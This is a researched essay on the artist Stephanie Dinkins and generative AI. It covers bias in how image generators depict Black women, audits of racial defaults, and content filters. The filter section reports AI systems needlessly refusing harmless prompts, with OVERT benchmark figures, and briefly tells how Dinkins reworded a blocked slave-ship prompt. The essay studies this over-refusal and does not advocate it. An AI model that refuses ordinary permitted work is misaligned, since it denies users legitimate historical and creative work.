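# Stephanie Dinkins on generative AI image and text tools

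## Who Stephanie Dinkins is and which tools she has used

Stephanie Dinkins (born 1964) is an American artist based in Brooklyn who has worked with artificial intelligence since 2014. She makes installations, videos and talking sculptures about race, gender, ageing and family memory. Since about 2016 she has also tested how well image generators depict Black women. She has objected to filters that block pictures of slavery, and has tried to make chatbots speak in Black vernacular, the varieties of English that many Black American communities use. Many other artists and researchers make similar criticisms, but fewer conclude, as she does, that the people whom these systems represent badly should use them and try to change them.

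Dinkins trained as a photographer and earned a master's degree at the Maryland Institute College of Art. She is now a professor of art at Stony Brook University in New York State, where she founded the Future Histories Studio. In May 2023 she became the first winner of the LG Guggenheim Award, a $100,000 prize for artists who work with technology (LG, 2023). She has no background in computing and works with programmers when a project needs them. In an essay for Mitra's *On Love & Data* (2024), the first monograph on Dinkins, the film curator Shari Frilot reports that Dinkins always tells audiences and students that she is not a coder or a technologist.

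This background shapes the kind of evidence she produces. In a *Community Perspective* interview with the research programme AI2050, she says she writes a prompt (the words that tell a system what is wanted), looks at the result, rewrites the prompt or tinkers with the software, and tries again. These trials by a persistent user with a trained eye can show that a failure happens, but not how often.

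### Bina48 and Not the Only One

In 2014 Dinkins was watching robot videos on YouTube with a class when she came across a clip of Bina48. Hanson Robotics released Bina48, a talking robotic head and shoulders with rubber skin, in 2010. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt had commissioned it as a likeness of her wife, Bina Aspen Rothblatt, who is Black, and its conversation is based mainly on more than a hundred hours of Bina Rothblatt's thoughts and memories. Dinkins noticed that most of the people talking to the robot in the videos were white. She told O'Dwyer (2023, *In 'Conversations with Bina48,' the artist brushes with the future*) that she wondered why she could not talk to it too. She travelled to Vermont to try to befriend it, and the filmed meetings became *Conversations with Bina48*, a project she still regards as unfinished.

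The robot Bina48 looked like a Black woman but could say little about being one. When Dinkins asked whether it knew racism, it answered "Well, I didn't have it" and changed the subject. In Scientific American's *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her*, a March 2026 interview, she recalls that the flatness of such answers frightened her. The robot's makers meant well, and she wondered what people who gave the matter no thought would make. In Rasheed and Dinkins's *Building Care into Data*, a conversation with the writer Kameelah Janan Rasheed, she suggested as an explanation that Bina48 had a broad dataset but not a particular one, and that data pulled from everywhere settles on the lowest common denominator. She based this view on conversation, not on inspecting the database, but it led her to the question behind all her later work, which is who defines Black people to machines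 and from what material.

Dinkins began by building her own talking machine, *Not the Only One* (2018), a glass sculpture with three women's faces moulded into its sides. Visitors speak to it, and it replies in a single first-person voice. The three women are Dinkins, her aunt and her niece, the eldest born in the American South in 1932 and the youngest in 1997. According to NVIDIA's *Not the Only One (chatbot) with 3D avatar*, the work draws on 40 hours of recorded oral history.

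Forty hours of interviews is far too little to teach a program ordinary English, so Dinkins needed a larger body of text as a base. Advisers suggested Wikipedia, but she refused because she thought it had particular ways of gatekeeping and of holding knowledge. Other collections seemed to her "violent", meaning that they carry the labels and stereotypes of popular media. Her example is film dialogue, in which Black characters were for a long time servants or supportive friends and seldom the lead.

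The example was probably a practical one. NVIDIA lists a "Deep Q&A repository" among the work's components, and GitHub has a public code base with nearly the same name, *DeepQA*. It builds a chatbot that predicts a reply to each sentence it receives. The default training data is movie dialogue, and the alternatives include film subtitles, conversations from the US Supreme Court and dialogues about the Ubuntu operating system. If Dinkins started from this code, as the name suggests, her family's everyday speech would have come from Hollywood movies unless she replaced the default data.

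She put together her own base dataset instead, from sources that had touched her family or that her family had touched. She told Scientific American that it had 40,000 lines and AI2050 that it had 80,000. She knew that either figure was tiny for the purpose. Dinkins uses the term "small data" for collections that a family or community makes about itself.

This approach made the sculpture less fluent. It sometimes answers correctly and sometimes produces a complete non sequitur, and TIME's *Stephanie Dinkins* quotes her remark that it "struggles to have fluid conversation". She told Scientific American that she prefers this to setting her family's history on top of "historic cruelty". Still, she had wanted to hand down her grandmother's outlook to later generations, and she admits that she never got a true memoir. She hadn't planned for visitors to coax and coach the halting machine, but she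 noticed that they did, whereas children often shout at Siri. She also let it absorb whatever visitors told it, including insults, because she wanted the work to reflect the society around it.

Dinkins chose the data for *Not the Only One* and accepted the output. She next turned to ready-made image generators, for which other people had already made the decisions about data, and she could see the effects of those decisions only in the results.

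### How a text-to-image generator works

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description. Its developers begin with training data, a very large set of pictures and captions, mostly from the web. UTA Libraries' *Stable Diffusion* (2023) explains that the model associates the images it receives with their tags, then applies what it has learned from one set of images to others.

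Most current generators do this by diffusion. During training, a program blends a captioned picture with random noise, like the snow on an untuned television. If x is the picture and ε the noise, the blend is √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, where a runs from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). A separate component turns the caption into a list of numbers. A neural network receives the blend and these numbers, and estimates ε. The program then compares the estimate with the true noise and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Over many examples, the network learns which shapes, colours and textures tend to go with which words.

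To make a new picture, the program starts with only noise. The network estimates how much of it does not belong in a picture that fits the prompt, the program removes part of that amount, and the cycle repeats, often tens of times, until the image is clear. In Sam Fox School's *Training and Critiquing AI through Art with Tiffany Calvert*, the artist Tiffany Calvert likens the process to abstract painting, which also puts interruptions into an image. The same prompt gives a different picture if the starting noise is different. The user only has to supply the prompt, but Replicate's *Make art with Stable Diffusion* explains other settings, including the number of steps and a "negative prompt" that lists what to keep out.

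Before diffusion models took over, the leading method was the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass, and the second network receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and classifies each as one or the other. Training them against each other improves both. A basic GAN doesn't take text as input. To generate pictures from text, developers either give both networks captions during training or use a separate model to score how well each picture fits the prompt and steer the generator towards a better score. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces a narrow range of pictures that the second network accepts as real and stops producing rarer kinds. The change from GANs to diffusion models matters for interpreting Dinkins's tests over time, because some of the improvement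 from her early pictures to her later ones would have come from better models regardless of what anyone did about race.

Both methods fill in details that the prompt leaves out. A prompt such as "a woman smiling in a garden" gives no age, race or hairstyle, but the picture must show a face with some skin colour. The model adds whatever usually accompanied those words in training. If 80% of the training pictures with "woman" in the caption showed white women, a model that copied its data faithfully would draw a white woman about 80% of the time when the prompt didn't specify race.

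A generator's pictures can be more lopsided than its training data. Many generators have a setting that makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, and turning it up reduces variety and favours the typical case. Captions can add to the effect if the people who write them mention race mainly when the subject is not white, because the word "woman" on its own then becomes more strongly associated with white faces. A generator's default is what it shows when the prompt leaves a feature open, and it can exist without anyone having chosen it. The reporter Zachary Small asked Stability AI, the company most closely associated with the Stable Diffusion models, about bias for a July 2023 New York Times article, *Black artists say AI shows bias, with algorithms erasing their history*. The company attributed the bias to "overrepresentation" in its data but did not say who was over-represented.

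Developers can alter the outcome at five points. They can change the training data, by adding pictures of underrepresented people or correcting captions, but they must then retrain the model at great expense. They can fine-tune the finished model, which is cheaper, by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of pictures. They can have the service rewrite prompts, so that "a doctor" sometimes becomes "a Black doctor" before the prompt reaches the model, and the user may never see the change. They can refuse prompts that contain certain words. Or they can use a second program to inspect each finished picture and withhold some of them.

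Only new training data and fine-tuning change the model itself. Rewriting and filtering control what users can ask for or see, but leave the model's associations unchanged. Users therefore cannot tell from a refusal what the model could have drawn, and someone who uses a generator through a website often cannot tell which of the five caused a disappointing result.

### The tools, with dates

Published accounts of Dinkins's work identify these ready-made tools:

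- 2021: a text-to-image GAN, for a series of prints and five-second videos of smiling women. The credit lines in the monograph do not name the model.
- By July 2023: Stable Diffusion, a family of diffusion models first released in 2022. Verse's *Okra Continuum* credits it, along with editing by hand, for the backgrounds in her series of 100 images about an okra pod's travels.
- By July 2023: Replicate, a hosting service that runs models on its own computers for people who send it prompts. Small reports that she used it but does not name the model she ran there.
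- By October 2025: ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for first drafts of the translations in her story-collecting app, which native speakers then refined.
- October 2025: a customised open image model, run through ComfyUI, for her installation in Brooklyn. This and the use of ChatGPT appear in Stony Brook University's *If We Don't, Who Will?* (2025).

Dates marked "by" come from the earliest dated account, so she may have started using the tool sooner. The list is also incomplete for her early work, because Small traces her experiments with pictures of Black women to seven years before 2023 but doesn't name the first software she used.

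ComfyUI is a free interface for running image-generation models. The user connects boxes that each handle one stage, such as loading a model, encoding the prompt, removing the noise or saving the picture. The user can swap one model for another, add a fine-tuned supplement or change a single stage, and then compare the results. *Visual Node Programming and Bias Awareness in AI* proposes to teach art and fashion students about bias in this way, with exercises that compare prompts side by side, though the classroom trials are planned for the 2026–27 academic year. Dinkins has a similar reason for using ComfyUI. She told Stony Brook University that anyone can get it, and that she wants people to see that "these systems aren't mysterious".

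Commercial AI is therefore only part of Dinkins's practice. ChatGPT is commercial AI, since OpenAI keeps the model on its own machines and decides what users may do with it. Stable Diffusion is an open model, so anyone can download its files, run them on an ordinary home computer and modify them. Thousands of adapted versions circulate online. Replicate falls in between. The company sells access to models, many of them open, but users must follow its rules even when the model itself comes with none.

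Open models also have limits. Stability AI, a business, contributed the computing power for the first Stable Diffusion. Much of how the model was made, from data gathering to later refinement, remains confidential or too technical for most users to follow. People who download an open model can remove its filters and fine-tune it on pictures they choose, but they still start with associations the model learned from other people's pictures and captions. Dinkins had gone to great lengths to avoid this with *Not the Only One*.

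## How image generators have depicted Black women in her tests

For years Dinkins has asked image generators for a Black woman smiling or a Black woman crying. The results have disappointed her in different ways at different times, and the failures can be grouped into three kinds. In a distortion, the generator mangles the face or hair. With a white default, the generator shows a white person unless the prompt specifies another race. Flatness is harder to define. The image is convincing but reflects little knowledge of the people it shows, such as how they braid their hair or what their city looks like. Dinkins used the word "flat" in Scientific American to describe Bina48's answers about race, but it also fits images.

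### The first tests and the 2021 series

The first result Dinkins recalls, for the prompt "a Black woman crying", was a pink-shaded humanoid in a black cloak. She told Small that she had expected "a little more semblance of Black womanhood". The generator may have applied "black" to the clothing as a colour and given the figure whatever skin colour usually went with the word "woman".

The date of Dinkins's first tests is uncertain. Small puts them in 2016, and a caption printed with the New York Times article gives the same year for the crying picture and names the platform as Runway ML. But Runway only started in 2018, and in a 2026 interview Dinkins placed the test "maybe six or seven years ago", which would mean 2019 or 2020. The later date is more likely. Another caption dates her distorted pictures of a "Black woman smiling" to 2020. Runway ML offered many models, so knowing the platform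 doesn't identify the one she used.

Dinkins turned these trials into *A ____ woman smiling* (2021), a series of three five-second videos and three prints on aluminium, each 20 inches square. A text-to-image GAN produced all of them from prompts she wrote about Black or African American women smiling, and about dark skin. The Brooklyn Rail's *Stephanie Dinkins: On Love and Data* (2022), a review of the Queens Museum exhibition, describes one print as a leathery form, barely recognisable as human, like a tree stump with two mouths and no eyes. The other two look more like faces, but misassembled, blurred and swollen.

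Dinkins also noticed that small changes in wording had large effects. In Pulp's *The Future Is NOW*, a review of the same exhibition in Michigan in 2021, she says that "an African American woman smiling" gave a more recognisable picture than "a Black woman smiling", but the woman seemed "pinned to a time in the past". When she added dark skin, the picture turned abstract and "psychologically dark", as if based on the idea of the colour and not on a person. The stump may well have come from a prompt of this kind, although neither review matches prints to prompts. Her observations fit the guess about the black cloak, since "African American" can't be mistaken for the colour of an object. The dated look could have come from the training data, if many pictures captioned "African American" were historical photographs.

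The blank in the title stands for what a user has to add to get a picture of a Black woman. Dinkins found that the model produced a white woman by default, so a user who wants one can leave the blank empty. Linguists call a category that needs no label "unmarked." In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) cites a 2022 study by Wolfe and Caliskan that found the same asymmetry in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP tended to label white and male faces simply "person" and to mark race or gender for everyone else. Many GAN tools of 2021 used CLIP to steer the picture towards the prompt. If Dinkins's tool did, the white default may have come from CLIP rather than the GAN.

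### From mangled faces to near-photographs

By July 2023 the technology had improved, but Dinkins told Small she was relying on "runaround terms", indirect wording meant "to give the machine a chance to give me what I wanted". Whether she wrote "African American woman" or "Black woman", the generators still mangled facial features and hair textures at rates Small calls high but does not quantify. Small also tried "Black woman smiling" in DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time. According to the captions in The New York Times, those images also had distorted faces, including one with a five o'clock shadow.

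Her most recent account is very different. In *Issue No. 05*, an undated interview in the magazine Beyond Noise, she says that the prompt about a Black woman crying now returns pictures "almost indistinguishable from reality". *Beyond Noise Issue 5 Covers*, a listing on the fashion site Models.com, dates the issue to April 2026, and *Charlie Jones* (2026), a page about one of the shoots from the modelling agency The Lions Management, calls it the spring/summer 2026 issue. Yet only six months earlier, in October 2025, Stony Brook University quoted her as saying "Almost anything I put in gives me a white person back" unless she really worked on the prompt and adjusted the model.

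These statements are compatible. The one in Beyond Noise is about fidelity, since the prompt she mentions already contains the word "Black", while the one from October 2025 is mainly about what a generator draws by default. A generator could draw a Black woman flawlessly whenever a prompt asked for one and still draw a white woman for nearly every other prompt. The statements may also describe different tools. The 2025 remark concerns the customised model in her Brooklyn installation, which turned visitors' stories into pictures, but she didn't name the system she meant in 2026. People telling stories about themselves seldom mention their race, so the installation would have shown the default repeatedly.

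Still, her remark about having to work on the prompt suggests that naming a race was not always enough. She layers descriptions, as in "a woman who is black, brown, peach", and has consulted cosmetics databases to learn how people describe skin tones. These are a sensible source because make-up companies need names for many more shades than the usual racial categories provide. Some research also supports the idea that a racial label alone gives poor control. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan of how generators depict stigmatised groups, in which prompts that named an ethnicity produced the least varied skin tones. Dinkins hasn't published before-and-after pictures that would show how well layering works.

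All of this evidence consists of an artist's recollections and a handful of published pictures, without prompt logs or sample counts. An artist also has good reason to exhibit the most striking results. A bigger problem is that Dinkins doesn't report what the same systems produced for "a white woman smiling". Generators of that period also distorted many white faces, so her pictures show that the systems depicted Black women badly without establishing that they depicted them worse than anyone else.

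Her image tests also provide little direct evidence of flatness. TIME reports that the AI systems she worked with seemed unable to produce culturally specific references, but it gives no example images. Two other artists have tested this more directly.

### Blonde braids and buildings in Dakar

Minne Atairu, an artist who was a doctoral candidate at Columbia University's Teachers College in 2023, uses hair as a test case. She said in Le Random's *Minne Atairu on Shaping Our Own Image* that hair is a very political form of expression for Black women, some of whom have risked their jobs by wearing it naturally. In her *Blonde Braids Study*, she asked version 4 of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, for studio portraits of twins with "blue-black" or "plum-black" skin and blonde braids.

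Atairu (2023), in *Portraits of Mami Wata*, reports that many of the pictures showed fraternal twins with caramel skin. Sometimes both twins were lighter than she had asked for, and sometimes only one was. Their hair was often wavy and unnaturally silky, as if straightened with heat or chemicals. She compares this to real discrimination, including the case of a Black woman whose employer told her to remove her blonde highlights or resign.

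Atairu's result blurs the distinction between defaults and flatness. She had specified the skin colour in unusual detail, so the program should not have used a default in the strict sense. But in photographs, blonde hair mostly appears with light skin and straight or wavy hair, and one word in the prompt seems to have shifted the rest of the picture towards that combination. She told Small that the program was drawing on a body of images "geared toward white people". In a statement for Verse, she blames gaps in the training data for a "flattened representation" of Black identity. The pictures were polished by then, whereas earlier versions of Midjourney had given her distorted faces with what looked like a dog's nose. She had planned to use image generators with young students of colour in the South Bronx, but came to worry that the programs would lighten the children's skin when they tried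 to make pictures of themselves.

During her interview with Small, the Senegalese artist and curator Linda Dounia Rebeiz asked DALL-E 2 for buildings in Dakar, her home city. It produced arid desert landscapes and ruined buildings, although Dakar is a large coastal capital. Such pictures can be wrong without any malformed features, and a viewer who had never seen the city might have accepted them. In Artnet News' *In Pictures*, she lists other failures she has encountered, including distorted faces and bodies, poorly defined hair, and types of braid and clothing that the generators get wrong. She also says that the Black artists in an online exhibition she curated got usable results only by "endlessly re-prompting" and correcting the pictures afterwards.

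Atairu and Rebeiz used different tools from Dinkins and had different aims, but all three had similar problems, so Dinkins's results are unlikely to be a quirk of one system or of how she wrote prompts. Like her, though, Atairu and Rebeiz were looking for failures, and neither reports how often they occurred.

### What the audits found

The best-known early audit is Bloomberg's 2023 analysis of more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images. According to Small, people with lighter skin typically appeared in high-paying jobs, while people with darker skin appeared as dishwashers and housekeepers. According to the summary of *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, the disparities were more extreme than those in the real world. Newer models have since replaced the one Bloomberg tested, so its figures can't show whether Dinkins's October 2025 complaint was accurate.

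Balestri's audit comes much closer. It covers Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood in late January 2026. Balestri ran four prompts that leave race open ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic") 400 times each on both models. Face-analysis software classed 96.4% of the 3,200 people as white. It classed none of the people in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black, and 38 in GPT Image's 1,600.

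The two models differed greatly on gender but hardly at all on race. About 94% of the people in Gemini's images were women, while about 71% of those in GPT Image's were men.

Software that guesses race from a face makes mistakes, so Balestri also measured skin colour after correcting for the lighting. Nearly 90% of GPT Image's faces fell into types I and II, the palest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Gemini's skin tones were darker and more varied, although some of the difference may come from the blush it tended to put on women's cheeks. Balestri sent the prompts directly through the companies' programming interfaces, so the figures may not hold for consumer apps that rewrite prompts.

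Mucher and colleagues tested prompts with more context. They wrote 150 prompts, such as "a person from Baltimore", that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and made 100 images per prompt with each of three generators. They compared the apparent race of the people in the images with US census figures. All three generators showed too few Black people. Google's Imagen 4 Fast did worst, with 172 Black faces in about 15,000 images, and it fell short of the census figure for the Black share on every prompt where that figure was above 5%.

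Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo under-represented white people as well, because it drew so many Asian faces. Mucher and colleagues measure the mismatch with total variation distance, the smallest fraction of images that would have to change group to match the census. The average was 0.45 for Stable Diffusion and 0.31 for both Imagen and Flux Schnell, the third generator. Stable Diffusion also produced the widest range of skin tones and the darkest ones, so a user who wants dark skin might prefer it even though it matched the census worst.

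It's also debatable whether the census is the right benchmark. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, criticizes audits for often treating equal shares for every group as fair without a "well-justified target". Mucher and colleagues don't endorse the census as a goal either. They point out that only 5% of American lawyers are Black, and ask whether a generator should reproduce that figure or show something better.

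Mucher and colleagues measured how much the generated faces resembled one another, which is one part of flatness. They used face-recognition software to turn each face into a list of numbers, then compared the lists. In all three generators, the Black faces resembled one another more than the faces in other racial groups did. In Imagen, the average similarity was 0.405 among the darkest faces and 0.183 among those in the next band of skin tones, though the darkest band had only 40 faces. But Balestri notes that US government tests found large differences between demographic groups in how often face recognition mistakes one person for another. The software may therefore be exaggerating the resemblance, and Mucher and colleagues didn't check it against photographs of real people.

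In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026 for pictures of people from 14 racial, ethnic and national categories, without mentioning looks. They scored the 51,300 faces for attractiveness and had 550 American adults rate a sample. The raters found the generated faces more attractive than photographs of real people in each of six broad racial and ethnic categories. Attractiveness isn't the same as fidelity, but badly distorted faces would hardly have scored so well. This supports Dinkins's statement that gross distortion has become rare, at least in simple portraits.

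The improvement was uneven. On both of the main automated measures, faces from prompts for white people scored higher than faces from prompts for Black people in every one of the 27 generators. The scoring software could itself favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied it to real photographs. The gap between white and Black faces on the two measures was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, and 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated images. The generators therefore widened any gap that the software itself produced. This comparison, which Dinkins's own tests lack, suggests that the generators do render Black faces less well by a conventional standard, even when nothing in the faces is malformed.

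These three audits provide little evidence about hair, which matters so much to Atairu. Balestri measured skin, as did Mucher and colleagues, while Alvero and colleagues used hair only as a statistical control. The best recent evidence is a small study by Jennifer Turner and Amani Danridge-Boston, described in the University of Maryland's *UMD Researcher Works to Analyze and Reduce Stereotypes of Black Girls*. Over four rounds of prompting, they tried to get ChatGPT to make a dignified picture of a Black girl. The hair had improved, with a suitable range of natural styles, but the figures still reflected old images of Black women. Early pictures showed young Black women partly undressed until the researchers specified items of clothing, and other stereotypes appeared in later rounds.

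### The companies' replies and her answer

In 2023 Small asked the companies about the artists' complaints. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Alex Beck, called bias "an important, industrywide problem" and said the company was continuously trying to reduce it, but declined to say how many employees or how much money it had assigned to addressing racial bias. David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, asked people to send specific examples so the company could investigate. Stability AI planned to work with others in the industry on evaluating bias across more countries and cultures.

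Only OpenAI had described a result that outsiders could check. In 2022 it said that new techniques would make DALL-E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". Those techniques may have improved DALL-E 2, but a later OpenAI model produced 38 Black faces in Balestri's 1,600 images. Users can answer Holz's request for examples with a screenshot of a badly drawn dog's nose, but the request works badly for a model's defaults, because a single picture of a white woman is not an error.

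Dinkins had anticipated something like this. "Improvements obscure some of the deeper questions we should be asking about discrimination," she told Small, and she asked whether people could rest once a system could make a high-fidelity picture of a Black woman crying or smiling. The audits strongly support her point. Anyone can see a mangled face, but somebody has to count hundreds of pictures to find out what a generator depicts by default, so users have less reason to complain as fidelity rises.

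She also objects to who makes the technology, telling Beyond Noise that it is still "not of my making, or my community's making", even if its pictures look more correct. James Dobson, a cultural historian at Dartmouth College, similarly told Small that the problem is "more complicated than data bias", because engineers build on earlier systems whose makers were mostly white men and seldom discussed race. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared 91 research papers with 28 articles and reports for the public. The public writing traced harm to historical and systemic causes, while the research papers mostly attributed it only to the dataset and recommended technical fixes.

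Dinkins wants systems to know Black people "in nuanced ways", but she hasn't explained how to tell when they do, so a developer can't do much with that goal yet. Atairu's braids and Rebeiz's buildings are more practical tests because someone who knows the hairstyle or the city can judge the picture immediately.

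## What content filters and standard English leave out

Atairu and Rebeiz could judge their results because the generators gave them pictures. Generative tools can also leave a subject out entirely. An image generator may refuse to draw something, or a chatbot may rewrite a dialect in standard English. These omissions are harder to notice than a distorted face because people who never ask for the missing subject don't find out that it is missing.

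### The slave ship

Dinkins ran into a refusal in connection with *Okra Continuum*, her series of 100 images about an okra pod's travels, with backgrounds made in Stable Diffusion. The online gallery Feral File released the series as NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns a work, and each purchase revealed another piece of the story online. Feral File's record is dated 7 March 2023, and HOLO's *Veteran Digital Art Curator Christiane Paul Ignites NFT “Chain Reaction”* (2023) gives the same date for the exhibition that included the series.

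Enslaved people and settlers brought okra to North America, according to Verse, and the plant continued to feed people in places that were often hostile to them. A slave ship therefore belongs near the centre of the story, but the hosting service Replicate blocked Dinkins when she tried to make pictures of one. She reworded her request and got only an approximation of what she wanted, according to The Star's *AI bias as clear as black and white* (2023), a reprint of Small's article.

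The artist Auriea Harvey had a similar experience with Midjourney. When she tried to find out what its database "knew about slave ships", Midjourney warned her that it would suspend her account if she continued. Such threats are common. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) describes facing the threat of suspension in personal run-ins with moderation at Twitter, Pinterest and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Grimm's evidence is one user's experience, but it helps explain why a refusal can affect more than a single picture, since an artist who depends on an account has good reason to drop the subject.

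Dinkins argues that companies respond to complaints of bias by banning terms without distinguishing abuse from history, so a measure meant to help Black users removes part of Black history. "I find those erasures as dangerous as any bias," she told Small. In an August 2023 piece for the Rockefeller Foundation, she compared the companies' approach to taking "a giant ax" to the problem.

The Star gives the first step some support, reporting that companies had banned words such as "slave" and "fascist" to reduce racial bias and hateful images. But it doesn't name the companies or establish that Replicate's refusal came from such a list. Dinkins's suggestion that the companies wanted to satisfy "the equity people" is a guess about motive. A company might also block "slave" because of its use in sexual prompts, or block scenes of suffering in general.

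Blunt filters also block historical subjects that have nothing to do with race. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* found that Microsoft's image generator refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" alone. No plausible policy would block only the full names. The second step of Dinkins's argument is therefore sound even where the first is uncertain.

The third step is more debatable. A refusal deletes nothing from an archive, and anyone can still look up the 1788 diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*. A generated image of a slave ship would also not be a historical record. Her fear that "we are just going to forget how we got here" depends on how much people come to rely on generators to picture the past. If a teacher used one to illustrate a lesson on Atlantic trade and got every kind of ship except a slave ship, the lesson would be misleading. Nobody has measured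 whether such omissions do as much damage as biased pictures.

### The case for filters

One argument for filters is that many people want to make degrading pictures and can now do so with little effort. Greene (2026), in *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*, describes videos of Black women boasting about selling their food stamps for cash, which spread on TikTok in November 2025. Users had generated the women with OpenAI's Sora, but Fox News reported the story as real before correcting it. Open models give even less protection. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five of them, and all readily produced violent and stereotyped images. Automated moderation missed a substantial amount of the harmful material.

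A company can also learn little about a user from a short prompt. A historian and a racist might both ask for a picture of captives in the hold of a ship, and their different purposes may only become clear when one of them posts it with a joke underneath. A company that answers millions of requests can't question each user, so it can either refuse the whole subject, which blocks the historian as well as the racist, or allow it and accept some abuse.

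Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *OVERT*. They wrote harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft, and paired them with harmful versions. For the harmful prompts, they counted an outcome as safe if the system refused or the picture was harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe outcome |
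|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

The refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. The comparison is still useful because it shows that safety and needless refusal rose together across systems and types of content, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean an identical ordering). A company that only loosens its filter should therefore expect more harmful pictures.

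But the trade-off isn't fixed, since DALL-E 3 did better than FLUX and Imagen on both measures when used through the developer interface. Cheng and colleagues credit its filter, which uses a language model to assess the prompt. The same image model refused almost three times as many harmless prompts through ChatGPT, probably because OpenAI set stricter rules for the general public, so much of what users can't get depends on company policy.

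Some filters even refused harmless prompts while accepting harmful ones. For example, a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while the paired prompt for a realistic scene of smugglers at work was accepted. Rewording a harmless prompt reduced refusals but often changed its meaning. Human judges found that only 44% of the reworded prompts in the "illegal activities" category kept their original meaning. Dinkins likewise got only an approximation of the ship she wanted.

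Dinkins responds to the case for filters by saying that rules should be specific. In the Rockefeller Foundation piece, she asks how anyone could refer to what people historically said and did if every use of the n-word were banned. She also thinks it would be useful to ask people what AI needs from them, so that the rules reflect how the technology affects societies around the world. In her later interview with Beyond Noise, she adds that some biased material has historic value, so developers have to sort through it instead of removing it.

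The results for DALL-E 3 suggest that filters could be more precise. Dinkins doesn't say what a specific rule about slavery would permit, and she also criticises companies for making "small, piecemeal rules". A workable rule might allow pictures of slave ships, auctions and plantations but refuse those that mock enslaved people. It would still let through some pictures that people later misuse. It might also have missed the food-stamp videos, which were degrading even without a slur or a banned subject.

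### Gemini's soldiers and the generators since

The best-known example of a blunt correction came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." Meta's image generator had drawn similar criticism for its pictures of the American Founding Fathers.

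Gemini put people into scenes where they didn't belong, the opposite of refusing to depict them. The cause was much the same, because Google had applied a remedy for bias without regard to the historical period. The result could also hide racism, since an image of a racially mixed German army gives no hint of the Nazi state's racial policies.

Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 to see how such a correction works. When they asked for "a group of rich people", a language model expanded this into a longer prompt that began with "a diverse group". When they asked only for "rich people", the longer prompt didn't mention diversity, and the people in the pictures weren't diverse. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. A rule that depends on the words "a group of" treats modern pedestrians and wartime soldiers the same way, and it leaves the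 default in place for other prompts.

OpenAI has since relaxed its rules, and ChatGPT began to allow many, though not all, of the pictures it had once refused (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*). Refusals are now rare for everyday subjects. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 8,960 prompts to each of three commercial systems. Google's Imagen 4 answered every prompt, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 blocked about 1% even after repeated attempts. The blocked prompts were disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian countries.

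The maker's policy matters more when prompts describe violent events. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) compared Midjourney with Kandinsky, a Russian generator, on prompts about Russia's war against Ukraine. Midjourney generated images for every prompt, including those about events that never happened, such as a NATO occupation of Ukraine. Kandinsky blocked 49% of the prompts. It was especially unlikely to show attacks, but it did show some when the attacker was NATO.

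None of these audits has a category for slavery or historical atrocities, so they can't show how often a request for a slave ship fails today. Midjourney will depict a current war, which suggests that it has become more permissive since it threatened Harvey, but it could still block images of slavery. The most recent direct evidence comes from Dinkins, who says in the Beyond Noise interview, published in 2026, that a system refused to make a slave ship for something she was working on "recently". She calls the result "a hole in history". She doesn't name the system, and she may be retelling the earlier incident.

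Omissions can also happen without a refusal. Urman and colleagues examined the hidden step in which commercial systems rewrite a prompt. Companies have used this step to correct bias, but the study found that it can also add bias. Rewriting changed prompts about the United States least, while for many other countries it added a narrow set of stereotyped details, whatever the subject. To check that the rewriting was responsible, the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open models that don't rewrite prompts, and found that the stereotypes came from the rewritten versions.

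Chatbots also withhold text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes asking models to repeat passages on contested subjects. Some agreed but left out sections, GPT-5 most often. An open refusal like the one Dinkins received is frustrating, but it let her know what had been withheld.

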